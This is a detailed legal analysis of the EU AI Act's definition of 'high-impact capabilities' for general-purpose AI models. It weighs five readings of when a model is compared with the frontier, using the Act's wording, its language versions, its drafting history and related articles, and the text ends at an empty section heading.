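# When "high-impact capabilities" are judged under the EU AI Act: at market placement or continuously

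## The definition and the possible dates of comparison

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the law regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

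A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many applications. The usual examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. All providers of such models have certain duties, and some have extra ones because their models' capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The legislators did not specify the date for this comparison. A model that matched the best in 2024 may be far behind the best by the end of 2026, so whether its provider still has the extra duties depends on which year's models it is compared with.

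### The two tiers

The lower tier covers every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider is, roughly, the company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the basic duties in Article 53. A provider must keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model with public weights and a free licence need not keep the documentation or inform those companies, unless the model belongs to the upper tier.

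The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must also evaluate it (including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and mitigate systemic risks across the EU, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to do so up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The same maximum applies in the lower tier, so classification adds duties that a provider can breach but does not raise the maximum fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, dates the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, to 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply.

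Article 51, as reproduced in the European Commission's online edition of the Act (*Article 51*), sets out two ways to classify a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if "it has high impact capabilities", judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" such as benchmarks. Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can designate a model by its own decision if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in (a).

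Paragraph 2 then provides a shortcut to (a). A model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved. That is a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission's guidelines begin to treat a language-generating model as general-purpose. The threshold may change, since the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, an undated summary page, describes it as under review. The presumption makes many cases easy, because a rival's progress does not change how much computation went into a model, but it is only a proxy, and the test of capability remains.

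Under Article 3(64), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A systemic risk, under Article 3(65), has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread widely along the chain of companies and users that rely on a model. The definition of systemic risk therefore depends on the definition of high-impact capabilities, and neither includes a date.

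### Two measurements, each with its own date

To compare a model with the most advanced models, an evaluator has to measure the capabilities of both. The question of when to assess the model therefore involves two dates, one for each measurement, and these can differ.

Suppose a provider launches a model in June 2024 and leaves it unchanged, and an evaluator tests it in December 2026. Because the model has not changed, the result is good evidence of what it could do in June 2024. It is still an open question whether to compare that result with the best models of June 2024 or with those of December 2026.

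The distinction affects how much can be inferred from one sentence in the Act's preamble. The preamble's numbered recitals explain the articles but create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market", meaning after it is first made available in the EU. This may hint that classification continues after launch, but it is weak evidence about the frontier because it concerns people's knowledge of the model's own capabilities. Even if evidence about a model keeps arriving for years, the model could still be compared with its rivals as they stood on launch day.

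A model's capabilities can also actually change, for example when the provider trains it further. In that case, the date of the first measurement matters too. Let C(t) be the model's capability and F(t) the frontier at time t, and let t₀ be the date on which the provider places the model on the EU market.

The definition uses "models" in the plural, so F is most naturally read as the lowest level that still counts as "most advanced", which may be well below the leading model's score. If three models counted, with scores of 60, 55 and 50, F would be 50. It is hard to decide how many models belong in that group and how to reduce very different abilities to one number. The notation is only for keeping track of dates and doesn't resolve either question.

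### Five readings

Under the *placement reading*, the test is C(t₀) ≥ F(t₀). The evaluator compares the model with the frontier once, as both stood when the provider first made the model available in the EU, and the result is then fixed. Rivals' later progress does not release the provider from the extra duties, and a later upgrade does not trigger them as long as the upgraded model still counts as the same model.

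The *notification-date reading* keeps this one-off test but moves it to the day the provider notifies the Commission. It is based on Article 52(1), which requires a provider to notify within two weeks after the requirement for the upper tier "is met or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). Under the second condition, a provider may have to notify before the model is finished, so the test has to accept anticipated as well as achieved capability. If tₙ is the notification date and C* is the capability achieved or anticipated on that date, the condition is C* ≥ F(tₙ).

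Under this reading, early notification has the odd effect of lowering the bar while the frontier is rising. A model that its provider expects to score 49 would meet the test in the spring, when the frontier is 46, but not at its summer launch, when the frontier is 50. The reading is also circular. The duty to notify arises only once the model meets the requirement, or it is known that it will, so there must be some way to apply the test before any notification exists.

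On the *continuous reading*, a model belongs to the upper tier at any moment t if and only if C(t) ≥ F(t). It can leave the tier when rival models pull ahead and re-enter if its provider improves it enough.

Under the *entry-only reading*, a model has the status if C(s) ≥ F(s) at some moment s up to now. An upgrade two years after launch can bring a model into the upper tier, but the model does not leave that tier merely because the frontier has advanced. There may be other ways to leave it. For example, under Article 52(5), the provider of a model that the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision.

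The *fixed-level reading* compares the model's current capabilities with a fixed standard, the frontier when the Act entered into force: C(t) ≥ F(August 2024). Its supporters could cite the phrase "at the time of entry into force of this Regulation" in recital 111. But that phrase refers to the state of the art on which the legislators regarded training computation as one of the relevant approximations for capability, and does not specify which models set the standard.

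### An invented example

The scores in this example are made up. The frontier F is 50 in both mid-2024 and August 2024, 70 in mid-2025 and 95 in late 2026. Model X launches in mid-2024 with a score of 55, and its provider never improves it. Model Y launches at the same time with a score of 48, and an upgrade raises it to 72 in mid-2025.

The example assumes that the upgraded Y is legally still the same model, with no new placement date. It also assumes that Y's provider did not foresee the upgrade at launch and notifies the Commission when the upgrade arrives. The example ignores that the chapter on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. "Yes" in the table means that the model belongs to the upper tier.

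| Reading | X, mid-2024 | X, mid-2025 | X, late 2026 | Y, mid-2024 | Y, mid-2025 | Y, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Notification date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Entry-only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed level | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Model X is 15 points below the frontier by mid-2025 and 40 points below by late 2026, but this gap affects its provider only under the continuous reading. Model Y's upgrade to 72 counts under every reading except the placement reading. The placement reading also has an uncomfortable result in late 2026, when X, at 55, carries the extra duties and Y, at 72, does not.

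Three of the rows are identical only because of the two models chosen. A third model, Z, launching in late 2026 with a score of 60, would be far behind the frontier of 95. It would stay out of the upper tier on every reading except the fixed-level one, where its score would exceed the fixed level of 50. The notification-date and entry-only readings would differ if Y's provider had broken the rules by never notifying the Commission. The notification-date reading would then have no date for the comparison, while the entry-only reading would still put Y in the upper tier.

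Z also shows that the placement reading is not alone in treating a weaker model more strictly than a stronger one. On the entry-only reading, X is in at 55 in late 2026 and Z is out at 60, and the notification-date reading gives the same result. The reason is structural. All three of these readings tie the bar to some date in the individual model's history, so two models on sale on the same day can face different bars. On the continuous and fixed-level readings every model faces the same bar on any given day, and a stronger model can never be out while a weaker one is in. (This holds for the capability test alone. The Commission could still designate the stronger model.)

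The readings also differ in how many models they cover. Any model that meets the continuous test today, or met the test at placement, also meets the entry-only test, which a model can meet at any moment up to now. If the frontier only rises and models do not get worse, any model that reached the frontier after August 2024 also stays at or above the August 2024 level. Among recent models, the fixed-level reading therefore covers the most, and it covers more over time as ordinary models pass the old standard. Older models can be an exception. A model that led the field in 2023 but had fallen below the frontier by August 2024 would be covered under the entry-only reading but not under the fixed-level one.

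### The text after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but left the classification of general-purpose models unchanged. It is dated 8 July 2026, and much of it concerns high-risk AI systems, which a different part of the Act covers. In Article 3, it rewrote point 14, on safety components, and inserted points 14a and 14b, on small and mid-sized companies. The next amendment after Article 50 is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice, so Articles 51 to 55 stand as they were.

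The consolidated version of 27 July 2026, which merges the amendments into the original law, confirms this. The Commission's edition marks new and amended passages, and it marks none in Article 51. Article 3(64) has the same fifteen words as before in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, last updated on 30 July 2026.

The amending law's silence on the date of comparison is weak evidence for any of the five readings. The legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" because, in their words, it "does not provide the necessary clarity", but left the definition of high-impact capabilities, in the same article, unchanged. Perhaps they thought this second definition clear enough, but they may just as well never have considered its date in a law meant to simplify other things.

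### How EU lawyers interpret an open text

The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over the Act's meaning, but no known judgment settles the date of comparison. Until one does, lawyers have to apply the Court's methods of interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which addresses a different question about general-purpose models, lists the common ones. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation looks at the surrounding provisions and related law, and teleological interpretation looks at the purpose of the term or the statute. The study also considers general principles of EU law, especially proportionality, which rules out burdens greater than the aim requires, and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that makes a provision effective. Purpose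 cannot override clear wording, but context and purpose carry more weight where the wording leaves a gap. It therefore matters a great deal whether the fifteen-word definition in Article 3(64) specifies a time.

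## The wording of the definition and its drafting history

Article 3(64) contains no date and no adverb of time such as "currently". Any clue about time has to come from the tense of the verbs, the participle "recorded" and the superlative "most advanced".

### "Has", "match" and "exceed"

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs to the upper tier if it "has" high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. All three verbs are in the present tense. Someone who asks in late 2026 whether a model from 2024 "has" capabilities that "match" the best would normally mean the best of late 2026. This is the main textual argument for the continuous reading, which requires no added words in either provision. The placement reading requires adding something like "at the time of placing on the market", and the entry-only reading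 requires adding "or once had".

The argument from the present tense is weaker than it looks, because legislators write nearly all conditions in that tense, including those they mean to apply only once. A boxer counts as a lightweight if he "weighs" no more than 135 pounds, but officials weigh him once, usually the day before the fight, and the result holds even if he gains weight afterwards. We can infer from the tense that the condition must be true when someone checks it, but not when or how often to check. The main verb in Article 51 is "classified", and it is normal to classify something only once.

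The present-tense verbs also describe only the capability of the model under assessment, C in the notation of the previous section. The definition refers to the frontier F only through "recorded" and "most advanced", neither of which has a tense. The verbs are compatible even with the fixed-level reading, because a model on sale today can match or exceed a standard from August 2024.

The word "exceed" slightly favours the other reading, that capabilities are judged at market placement. A model can't exceed the most advanced models if it is itself the best of them, so the word fits best when a new model is compared with a standard that other models have already set, as at launch. This is weak evidence, because "match or exceed" is also ordinary English for "at least equal", and a model can exceed the minimum level of a group it belongs to. The word "match" means that the upper tier can never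 be empty under the continuous reading, because the leading model always matches itself.

### "Recorded"

"Recorded" could refer to a running record, like the high-jump record, or a fixed one, like the minutes of a meeting. In the running sense, it covers every capability that people have observed so far, and the threshold rises with each new observation. In the fixed sense, somebody has to draw up the record on a particular date, which would suit the placement reading or the fixed-level reading. The definition does not specify who would draw up such a record or where to find it, so the running sense is more natural.

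But a running record can still be checked as it stood on a single day. An official can ask what the high-jump record was on 1 June 2024, and an evaluator can ask what capabilities people had recorded by then. The word "recorded" therefore does not show whether the placement or the continuous reading is correct, although it affects how each works.

Suppose a provider launches a model in June 2024, and a year later researchers discover that a rival model from spring 2024 could do much more than anyone had noticed. Under the placement reading, the discovery should probably not raise the threshold for June 2024, because nobody had recorded the rival's extra capabilities by then. Now suppose a company withdraws the world's leading model from sale. Its capabilities remain on record, so under the continuous reading an overtaken model would probably not return to the upper tier just because a better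 rival had left the market.

The capabilities must also be recorded in "general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(63) defines to exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model that a developer is still testing in-house therefore arguably does not count towards the frontier until the developer places it on the market.

### "The most advanced"

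A rule about "the tallest buildings in the city" can cover whichever buildings are tallest when somebody applies it, or only the particular towers its author had in mind. The fixed-level reading requires the second meaning. Officials in 2026 would then judge new models against the leading models of August 2024, which nobody would now call the most advanced. Drafters who want a permanent standard can name the models or give the date, and the Act's drafters did neither.

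The superlative in "the most advanced models" counts heavily against the fixed-level reading, but it does not favor the continuous reading over the placement reading. The placement reading fits the superlative equally well because it compares each model with the most advanced models at the time of its launch. The standard can therefore move from one launch to the next.

The definition refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural. If that group is wide, the choice of date matters less, because a model takes longer to drop out of it. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, shortens the definition to capabilities "of the most advanced GPAI models". This paraphrase omits "match or exceed" and "recorded" and, like the definition, does not specify a date.

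### What the drafters left out

Opponents of the placement reading can point out that the drafters referred to market placement elsewhere in Article 3. They did so in the exception for research models in point 63, just before the definition, in point 23 on substantial modifications after a system is placed on the market, and in point 32 on the data used to test a system beforehand. They could have added a few words to the definition if they had wanted the comparison made at placement.

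The same reasoning counts against the continuous reading. In Article 9(2), the drafters described risk management for high-risk AI systems as a continuous process over a system's whole life. In Article 60(2), they allowed companies to test such systems in real-world conditions at any time before launch. Article 3(64) does not include the words "at any time", although the drafters could have added them.

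The two omissions count slightly more against the placement reading than against the continuous one. Articles 9 and 60 belong to the rules on high-risk systems, whereas points 63 and 64 are adjacent and deal with the same subject. A condition in the present tense can also apply at any time without the words "at any time", while a one-off comparison needs a date from somewhere. In recital 111, as the European Commission's page shows, the legislators repeated the definition without a date, shortly before a remark about training computation that they did tie to a date.

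The drafters may, however, have left out market placement because it seemed too obvious to mention. Article 3(3) defines a provider partly by the act of placing a model or system on the market, so they may have thought of that as the moment when a company takes on its duties. An argument from silence depends on the drafters having considered the question, and nothing in the text shows that they did.

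### The French, German and Spanish versions

The English text cannot settle the matter alone. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that a national court of last resort may decide a point of European law without referring it to the Court of Justice if the correct answer leaves no reasonable doubt. Before reaching that conclusion, the national court must bear in mind that the legislation exists in several languages and that all versions are "equally authentic", so interpreting it involves comparing them.

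This rule exists because Parliament and the Council adopt a regulation in all the official languages. No version is legally the original, even though negotiators do much of their drafting in English. If English had priority, a company in Lyon could not rely on the French text of a law that binds it.

Ukrow (2025), in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a German commentary on the Act's definitions, notes that the German Article 3(64) defines "Fähigkeiten mit hoher Wirkkraft", but the German Article 51 uses "Fähigkeiten mit hohem Wirkungsgrad". A lawyer with only the German text could argue that Article 51 contains an undefined term and that the comparison with the most advanced models does not apply to it. Ukrow treats the difference as an editorial slip, because the English and French versions each use one expression in both places.

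For the date of comparison, the relevant parts of Article 3(64) are these:

| Version | Comparison | Tense | Word for "recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | "match or exceed" | Present | "recorded" |
| French | "égales ou supérieures" (equal or superior) | None | "enregistrées" (recorded, registered) |
| German | "entsprechen oder … übersteigen" (correspond to or exceed) | Present | "festgestellten" (established, found) |
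| Spanish | "igualan o superan" (equal or exceed) | Present | "mostradas" (shown) |

The French version of the definition makes the comparison with two adjectives, "equal or superior", and no verb, so the comparison has no tense. This wording is consistent with the other three versions because it fits a comparison on any date. But a lawyer who bases the continuous reading on the present tense of "match" is relying on a feature missing from the French version, which is equally authentic.

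The words for "recorded" differ more. The European Union's Spanish text (2024) refers to capabilities "shown by" the leading models, which weakens the idea of a fixed record that somebody draws up on a set date. The European Union's German text (2024) uses "festgestellten", which suggests that somebody has examined the models and established what they can do. In all four versions, the capabilities have already come to light by the time of the comparison, so an evaluator cannot base the comparison on a guess about what rivals will achieve next year.

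None of the four language versions gives a date for judging capabilities. Where language versions conflict, the Court looks to the general scheme and purpose of the rules. Here they differ in nuance but all omit the date, so the result is much the same, and the answer has to come from outside the definition.

### The negotiations of 2023

The drafting history does little to settle when capabilities are judged, because the definition was added very late. According to Ukrow, neither "high-impact capabilities" nor "systemic risk" appeared in any of the three institutions' lists of definitions before the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a final text. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose models. The Council had defined "general-purpose AI system", and Parliament had defined that term as well as "foundation model" and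 "large training runs".

Parliament's definition of large training runs is the closest of these to the later upper tier. It covered the production of a powerful model that needs computing resources above a very high threshold. This test was absolute, so a rival's progress would not affect it. The negotiators dropped the definition and adopted a relative test of capability, together with a computing threshold that creates only a presumption.

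Parliament had also proposed a definition of "state of the art" that came closer to addressing timing. As Ukrow quotes it, the term meant the developed stage of technical capability "at a given time". Some of the people working on the Act were therefore aware that a technological standard has to be tied to a moment. But the definition did not specify which moment, and it was left out of the final list in Article 3. Its omission does not show that the negotiators rejected dates in general, because they may have dropped it for other reasons.

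In the final phase of the negotiations, Germany, France and Italy argued that foundation models should be subject only to self-regulation, with no sanctions. The negotiators were still debating whether to have binding rules for these models, so exactly when to compare them was probably not anyone's top priority.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2023. An unofficial and partial copy, Algolia's *Title-Viiia-General-Purpose-Ai-Models*, already contains the rule that a model belongs to the upper tier if "it has high impact capabilities". It also still has placeholders in its cross-references. The article on notification refers to "Article A(1)", other provisions refer to "Articles C and D", and the technical documentation is to follow "Annex XX". These placeholders don't directly show which date of comparison was intended, but they make it harder to believe that every missing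 phrase in this chapter was a deliberate choice.

Lawyers often interpret an EU rule by consulting the explanatory memorandum that accompanies the Commission's proposal. The 2021 memorandum does not explain this definition, which was added later. A dated trilogue draft with a phrase about market placement added or struck out would be much better evidence than anything in the earlier documents.

### The British definition of frontier AI

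A very similar phrase was already in use when the negotiators wrote theirs. In October 2023 the British government published *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different things and whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The summit declaration used almost the same words. The EU, France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among those that endorsed it on 1 November, about five weeks before the provisional agreement on the Act.

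The EU definition uses "recorded" where the British one uses "present", and it does not include "today's". If the negotiators started from the British sentence and deleted "today's", they presumably did not want to tie a permanent law to the models of autumn 2023. That would be further evidence against the fixed-level reading, though strictly it would apply to a level fixed in 2023, not one fixed when the Act entered into force.

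The deletion of "today's" does not help to choose between the placement and continuous readings, because "today" can mean the day of writing or whatever day the reader applies the rule. If the negotiators understood it in the second way, they deleted a word that would have supported the continuous reading. But they may have deleted it simply because it sounds odd in a statute. The other change, from "present" to "recorded", looks more substantive, since it moves the test from what the leading models can do to what people have observed them doing.

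All of this depends on the British text having influenced the European one, and their similarity is not enough to show that. Both groups of drafters were working on the same subject in the same months, and experts were using the same vocabulary. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, for instance, use "frontier AI models" as another name for advanced general-purpose models. Proving that the European drafters borrowed from the British text would require a negotiating draft or testimony from someone present at the negotiations.

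### Which readings survive the wording

The wording almost rules out the fixed-level reading, because a court adopting it would have to treat "the most advanced" models as a closed set, even though the legislators did not list those models or set a date for identifying them.

The notification-date reading also has serious problems. Neither Article 3(64) nor Article 51(1)(a) mentions notification, and a model does not yet "have" a capability that its provider merely expects it to reach. A narrower version, in which the provider notifies only after the model has met the test, could still be defensible. But the date of notification would then matter little, because the model would already have qualified.

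The continuous, entry-only and placement readings all remain possible. The continuous reading fits the definition best, since it takes the present tense at face value and adds nothing to the text. The entry-only reading fits only in part. The present tense allows a model to enter the upper tier at any time, but nothing in the definition keeps it there once it has fallen behind, so supporters of this reading have to argue that classification is a lasting act. The placement reading needs a date from elsewhere in the Act, which weakens it but doesn't rule it out, because a definition can leave its timing to the provisions that use it.

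## What the Act's other provisions imply about timing

Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII and the recitals that explain them put the definition to use. None of these specifies a date for the comparison either, but they contain deadlines, review periods and a power to update thresholds, some of which make more sense on one reading than on another.

### The compute presumption

The compute presumption uses a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so rivals' progress does not affect it. Training compute is counted cumulatively, so further training can raise a model's total but nothing can lower it. On all five readings, a model above the threshold therefore stays above it unless the Commission changes the threshold, and its provider starts out with the extra duties.

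The date of comparison therefore matters in only three situations. The first is when a provider tries to rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced models, because the date determines which models those are. The second is when a model is below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated it, because no presumption applies and only the comparison can put it in the upper tier. The third is when the Commission changes the threshold, which raises the question of whether the new threshold applies to models already on the market.

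Suppose two equally capable models launch on the same day, both level with the best. One took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the other 1.2 × 10^25. A year later, rivals overtake both. On the continuous reading, the first model leaves the upper tier at once, because it was there only by comparison with the best models. The provider of the second still faces the presumption and needs some procedure for rebutting it. On the placement and entry-only readings, both models stay in the upper tier. Any numerical threshold can treat similar models differently, but these two are treated differently only on the continuous reading.

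The presumption works much like the entry-only reading. Further training can push a model over the threshold long after launch, but rivals' progress never moves it back below. This gives the entry-only reading some support, since a presumption that stands in for a test should produce roughly the same results as the test. Opponents of that reading can reply that a presumption only settles what the Commission may assume without proof. The legislators made the threshold adjustable because they knew the assumption would become less accurate over time.

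Recital 111 could support the reading that capabilities are judged only at market placement. According to the European Commission's page, the recital counts computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". If later training did not count, the total would be fixed at launch, which fits that reading. But the recital only lists what the count "includes", and Article 51(2) covers all computation used for the model's training, so later training may also count.

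### Notification before launch

The two-week notification period in Article 52(1) can start before a model is finished. According to recital 112 (reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*), developers allocate computing resources before training starts, so they can know early that a model will cross the threshold. Early notice also helps the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, "anticipate the placing on the market" of models with systemic risk.

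This is a problem for the strictest form of the placement reading, which allows the comparison only on launch day. On that reading, no model could meet the requirement during training, yet the two-week period can clearly start then. Supporters of the placement reading can answer that a provider who notifies early is forecasting that its model will meet the requirement at launch, which is the event the AI Office wants to anticipate. This answer is strong enough that Article 52(1) counts only slightly against the placement reading.

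Article 52(1) is more of a problem for the continuous reading. On that reading, nearly every model that enters the upper tier eventually falls behind and leaves it, so exits would be about as common as entries. Yet the Act sets a deadline only for reporting entries. Providers have no duty to report an exit, and the Commission has no duty to confirm one. The best reply is that exits don't need the same treatment. The Commission has to know about new duties to enforce them, but a provider that wrongly assumes its duties have ended does so at its own risk.

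The last sentence of Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate a model that presents systemic risks if it has not been notified of the model. Recital 113 extends this to models whose qualifying features "had either not been known" or gone unreported. Article 90 also lets a scientific panel alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model "meets the conditions referred to in Article 51". None of these provisions sets a time limit, so the Commission can classify a model years after launch. This supports the entry-only and continuous readings, under which an upgrade can bring a model into the category, but only weakly, because the Commission could just as well be discovering late that the model had matched the frontier on launch day.

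### Arguments presented with the notification

Under Article 52(2), as published by the European Commission, a provider whose model meets the high-impact capabilities requirement may argue "with its notification" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". No provision describes a later opportunity to make this argument.

Article 52(2) is the best evidence for the notification-date reading, but it is not conclusive. A provider that notifies in January, before training, and launches in October must present its arguments with its notification, when nobody knows where the frontier will be at launch. It would therefore be natural to judge those arguments against January's models. However, a deadline for presenting evidence need not be the date the evidence is about, so the arguments could still concern the expected launch in October.

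The restriction also counts against the continuous reading. If a model lost its status whenever rivals pulled ahead, most providers would want to raise the point a year or two after launch, when Article 52(2) no longer helps them. The words "exceptionally" and "specific characteristics" also fit this reading poorly, since AI models normally fall behind, and they do so because of what other companies build. A supporter of the continuous reading can reply that Article 52(2) concerns only disputes at the start, and that a provider whose model has since fallen behind isn't asking for an exception, because the model no longer meets the basic condition in Article 51(1)(a).

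That reply is weaker where the Commission has already rejected a provider's arguments. Under Article 52(3), the model "shall be considered to be" one with systemic risk, and the paragraph contains no end date. The provider then faces a formal decision as well as a legal test. It would be odd if a competitor's product launch could cancel that decision without the Commission acting. Article 52(3) therefore moderately supports the view that the status lasts, at least for models that have been through this procedure.

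### Reassessment of designated models

Article 52(5) is the only provision on leaving the systemic-risk tier, and it applies to models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). The provider must wait six months after the designation before requesting a reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission "may decide to reassess" whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks, so it can decline a full review. If it maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

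Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from this. One argument is that the legislators wrote an exit procedure for designated models and deliberately omitted one for models classified for their capabilities, which would favour the placement and entry-only readings. The opposing argument is that a designated model needs a procedure because a Commission decision put it in the upper tier and another decision has to take it out. A model classified directly under Article 51(1)(a) needs no such decision, so its status could end as soon as it stops meeting the condition.

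Both arguments lead to awkward results. Suppose model A enters the upper tier by matching the frontier, without triggering the compute presumption, and the Commission designates model B because its impact is equivalent. Rivals overtake both in the same month. On the continuous reading, A leaves the tier immediately, while B's provider must wait out the six months, submit reasons and hope that the Commission uses its discretion. On the placement and entry-only readings, B can leave the tier but A cannot, even though A had the stronger claim to be among the most advanced models.

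It is hard to see why the legislators would have wanted either result. The missing procedure is some evidence against the continuous reading, because the legislators set detailed rules for how a small group of models exits and none for what would be a much larger group. But the word "still" shows that they did not regard systemic risk as a permanent property of a model. For designated models, that counts against any reading in which the result at launch is final.

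The Commission bases designations on Annex XIII, and several of its criteria measure things that can change after launch, such as the number of registered end-users and the model's reach. The Commission presumes reach to be high once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. A new model has few or no users at launch, so the Commission could hardly apply these criteria if it had to judge models only at placement. This is strong evidence that designation depends on a model's current state, but it is of little help in deciding when to judge capability under Article 51(1)(a), for which the number of users is irrelevant.

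Point (d) of the annex refers to "the state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality", a modality being a type of input or output such as text or images. This implies that each modality has its own frontier, and "state of the art" implies that these frontiers move. In 2027, the Commission may have to decide whether a model from 2025 has capabilities "equivalent" to high-impact ones. If it uses the 2027 thresholds, as the annex suggests, then under the placement reading it applies one standard to designated models and another to models classified under Article 51(1)(a). A supporter of that reading could accept the two standards, since designation exists to catch cases that the ordinary test misses. Point (d) therefore gives the continuous reading only modest support.

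Article 52(6) gives weaker support to the continuous reading. It requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and "keep that list up to date", which may suggest removing models that newer ones have overtaken. But the list would need regular updates even if overtaken models stayed on it, because companies keep launching new models. The Commission would also have to remove designated models after a successful reassessment under any reading.

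### Thresholds that "reflect the state of the art"

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act changes or adds to non-essential parts of a law. Recital 111 describes 10^25 FLOP as "an initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time". These passages and the superlative in the definition are together the strongest evidence against the fixed-level reading, because a standard that has to reflect the state of the art cannot stay at the level of August 2024.

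Article 51(3) gives the fixed-level reading one argument by mentioning "algorithmic improvements" as a reason for updating the threshold. When better algorithms allow developers to reach the same capability with less computation, a regulator who wants to keep covering that level of capability has to lower the threshold. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models would look at how much computation those models now use, and might well raise it. But the other example, "increased hardware efficiency", points towards raising the threshold, since cheaper computation allows ordinary models to exceed the old one. The two examples therefore support different readings, while the stated aim of reflecting the state of the art supports the reading based on the leading models.

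Article 51(3) does not help much in choosing between the placement and continuous readings. The frontier moves under both, so legislators would have needed a way to update a fixed threshold under either. The relevant question is which models a new threshold applies to.

### Would a higher threshold release existing models?

This question could soon matter in practice. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. As of April, the Commission had not committed to an update. The consolidated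 text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

Suppose the Commission raises the training-compute threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Model P took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and matched the best models when it launched in 2025. Model Q took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and was never close to them. Both have been classified as models with systemic risk because of the presumption.

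One answer is that the new threshold applies to P and Q from the day it takes effect. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its computation "is greater than" the threshold, and after the amendment the law contains only the new threshold. EU courts also normally apply a new rule immediately to the future effects of existing situations, unless the legislators provide otherwise. This answer also fits the purpose of the change. The Commission would be raising the threshold because 10^25 no longer distinguishes the most advanced models, so it would make little sense to keep applying the old threshold to the oldest models.

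The opposite answer relies on Article 52(1), under which the requirement "is met" on a particular day and a two-week notification period follows. On this view, P and Q qualified on that day under the threshold then in force, and a later amendment applies only to later models. If the Commission has rejected a provider's arguments under Article 52(3), a new threshold would not obviously cancel that decision. Another concern is that one delegated act could declassify dozens of models at once without anyone having examined them.

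The first answer is stronger on the text, because no provision preserves the effect of an old threshold. But it removes only the presumption. P could still be in the upper tier under Article 51(1)(a), and this depends on the date of comparison:

| Reading | Model P after the change | Model Q after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Stays, if the Commission can show that it matched the frontier at launch | Leaves |
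| Entry-only | Stays, on the same condition | Leaves |
| Continuous | Leaves if rivals have overtaken it | Leaves |

Under the second answer, the presumption continues to apply to both models. This is particularly hard on Q's provider, which had its chance to contest the classification when it submitted its notification. If it did not contest it then, Q could remain in the upper tier indefinitely without ever having been among the most advanced models.

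The same answer should apply whether the Commission raises or lowers the threshold. If raising it removes existing models from the upper tier, lowering it should add others, so a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could enter that tier years after launch. Article 111(3), the transition rule for models launched before August 2025, deals with when the duties start and does not settle this question. The Commission could probably avoid the dispute by stating in the delegated act which models the new threshold covers.

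### Recitals on capabilities and the model's lifecycle

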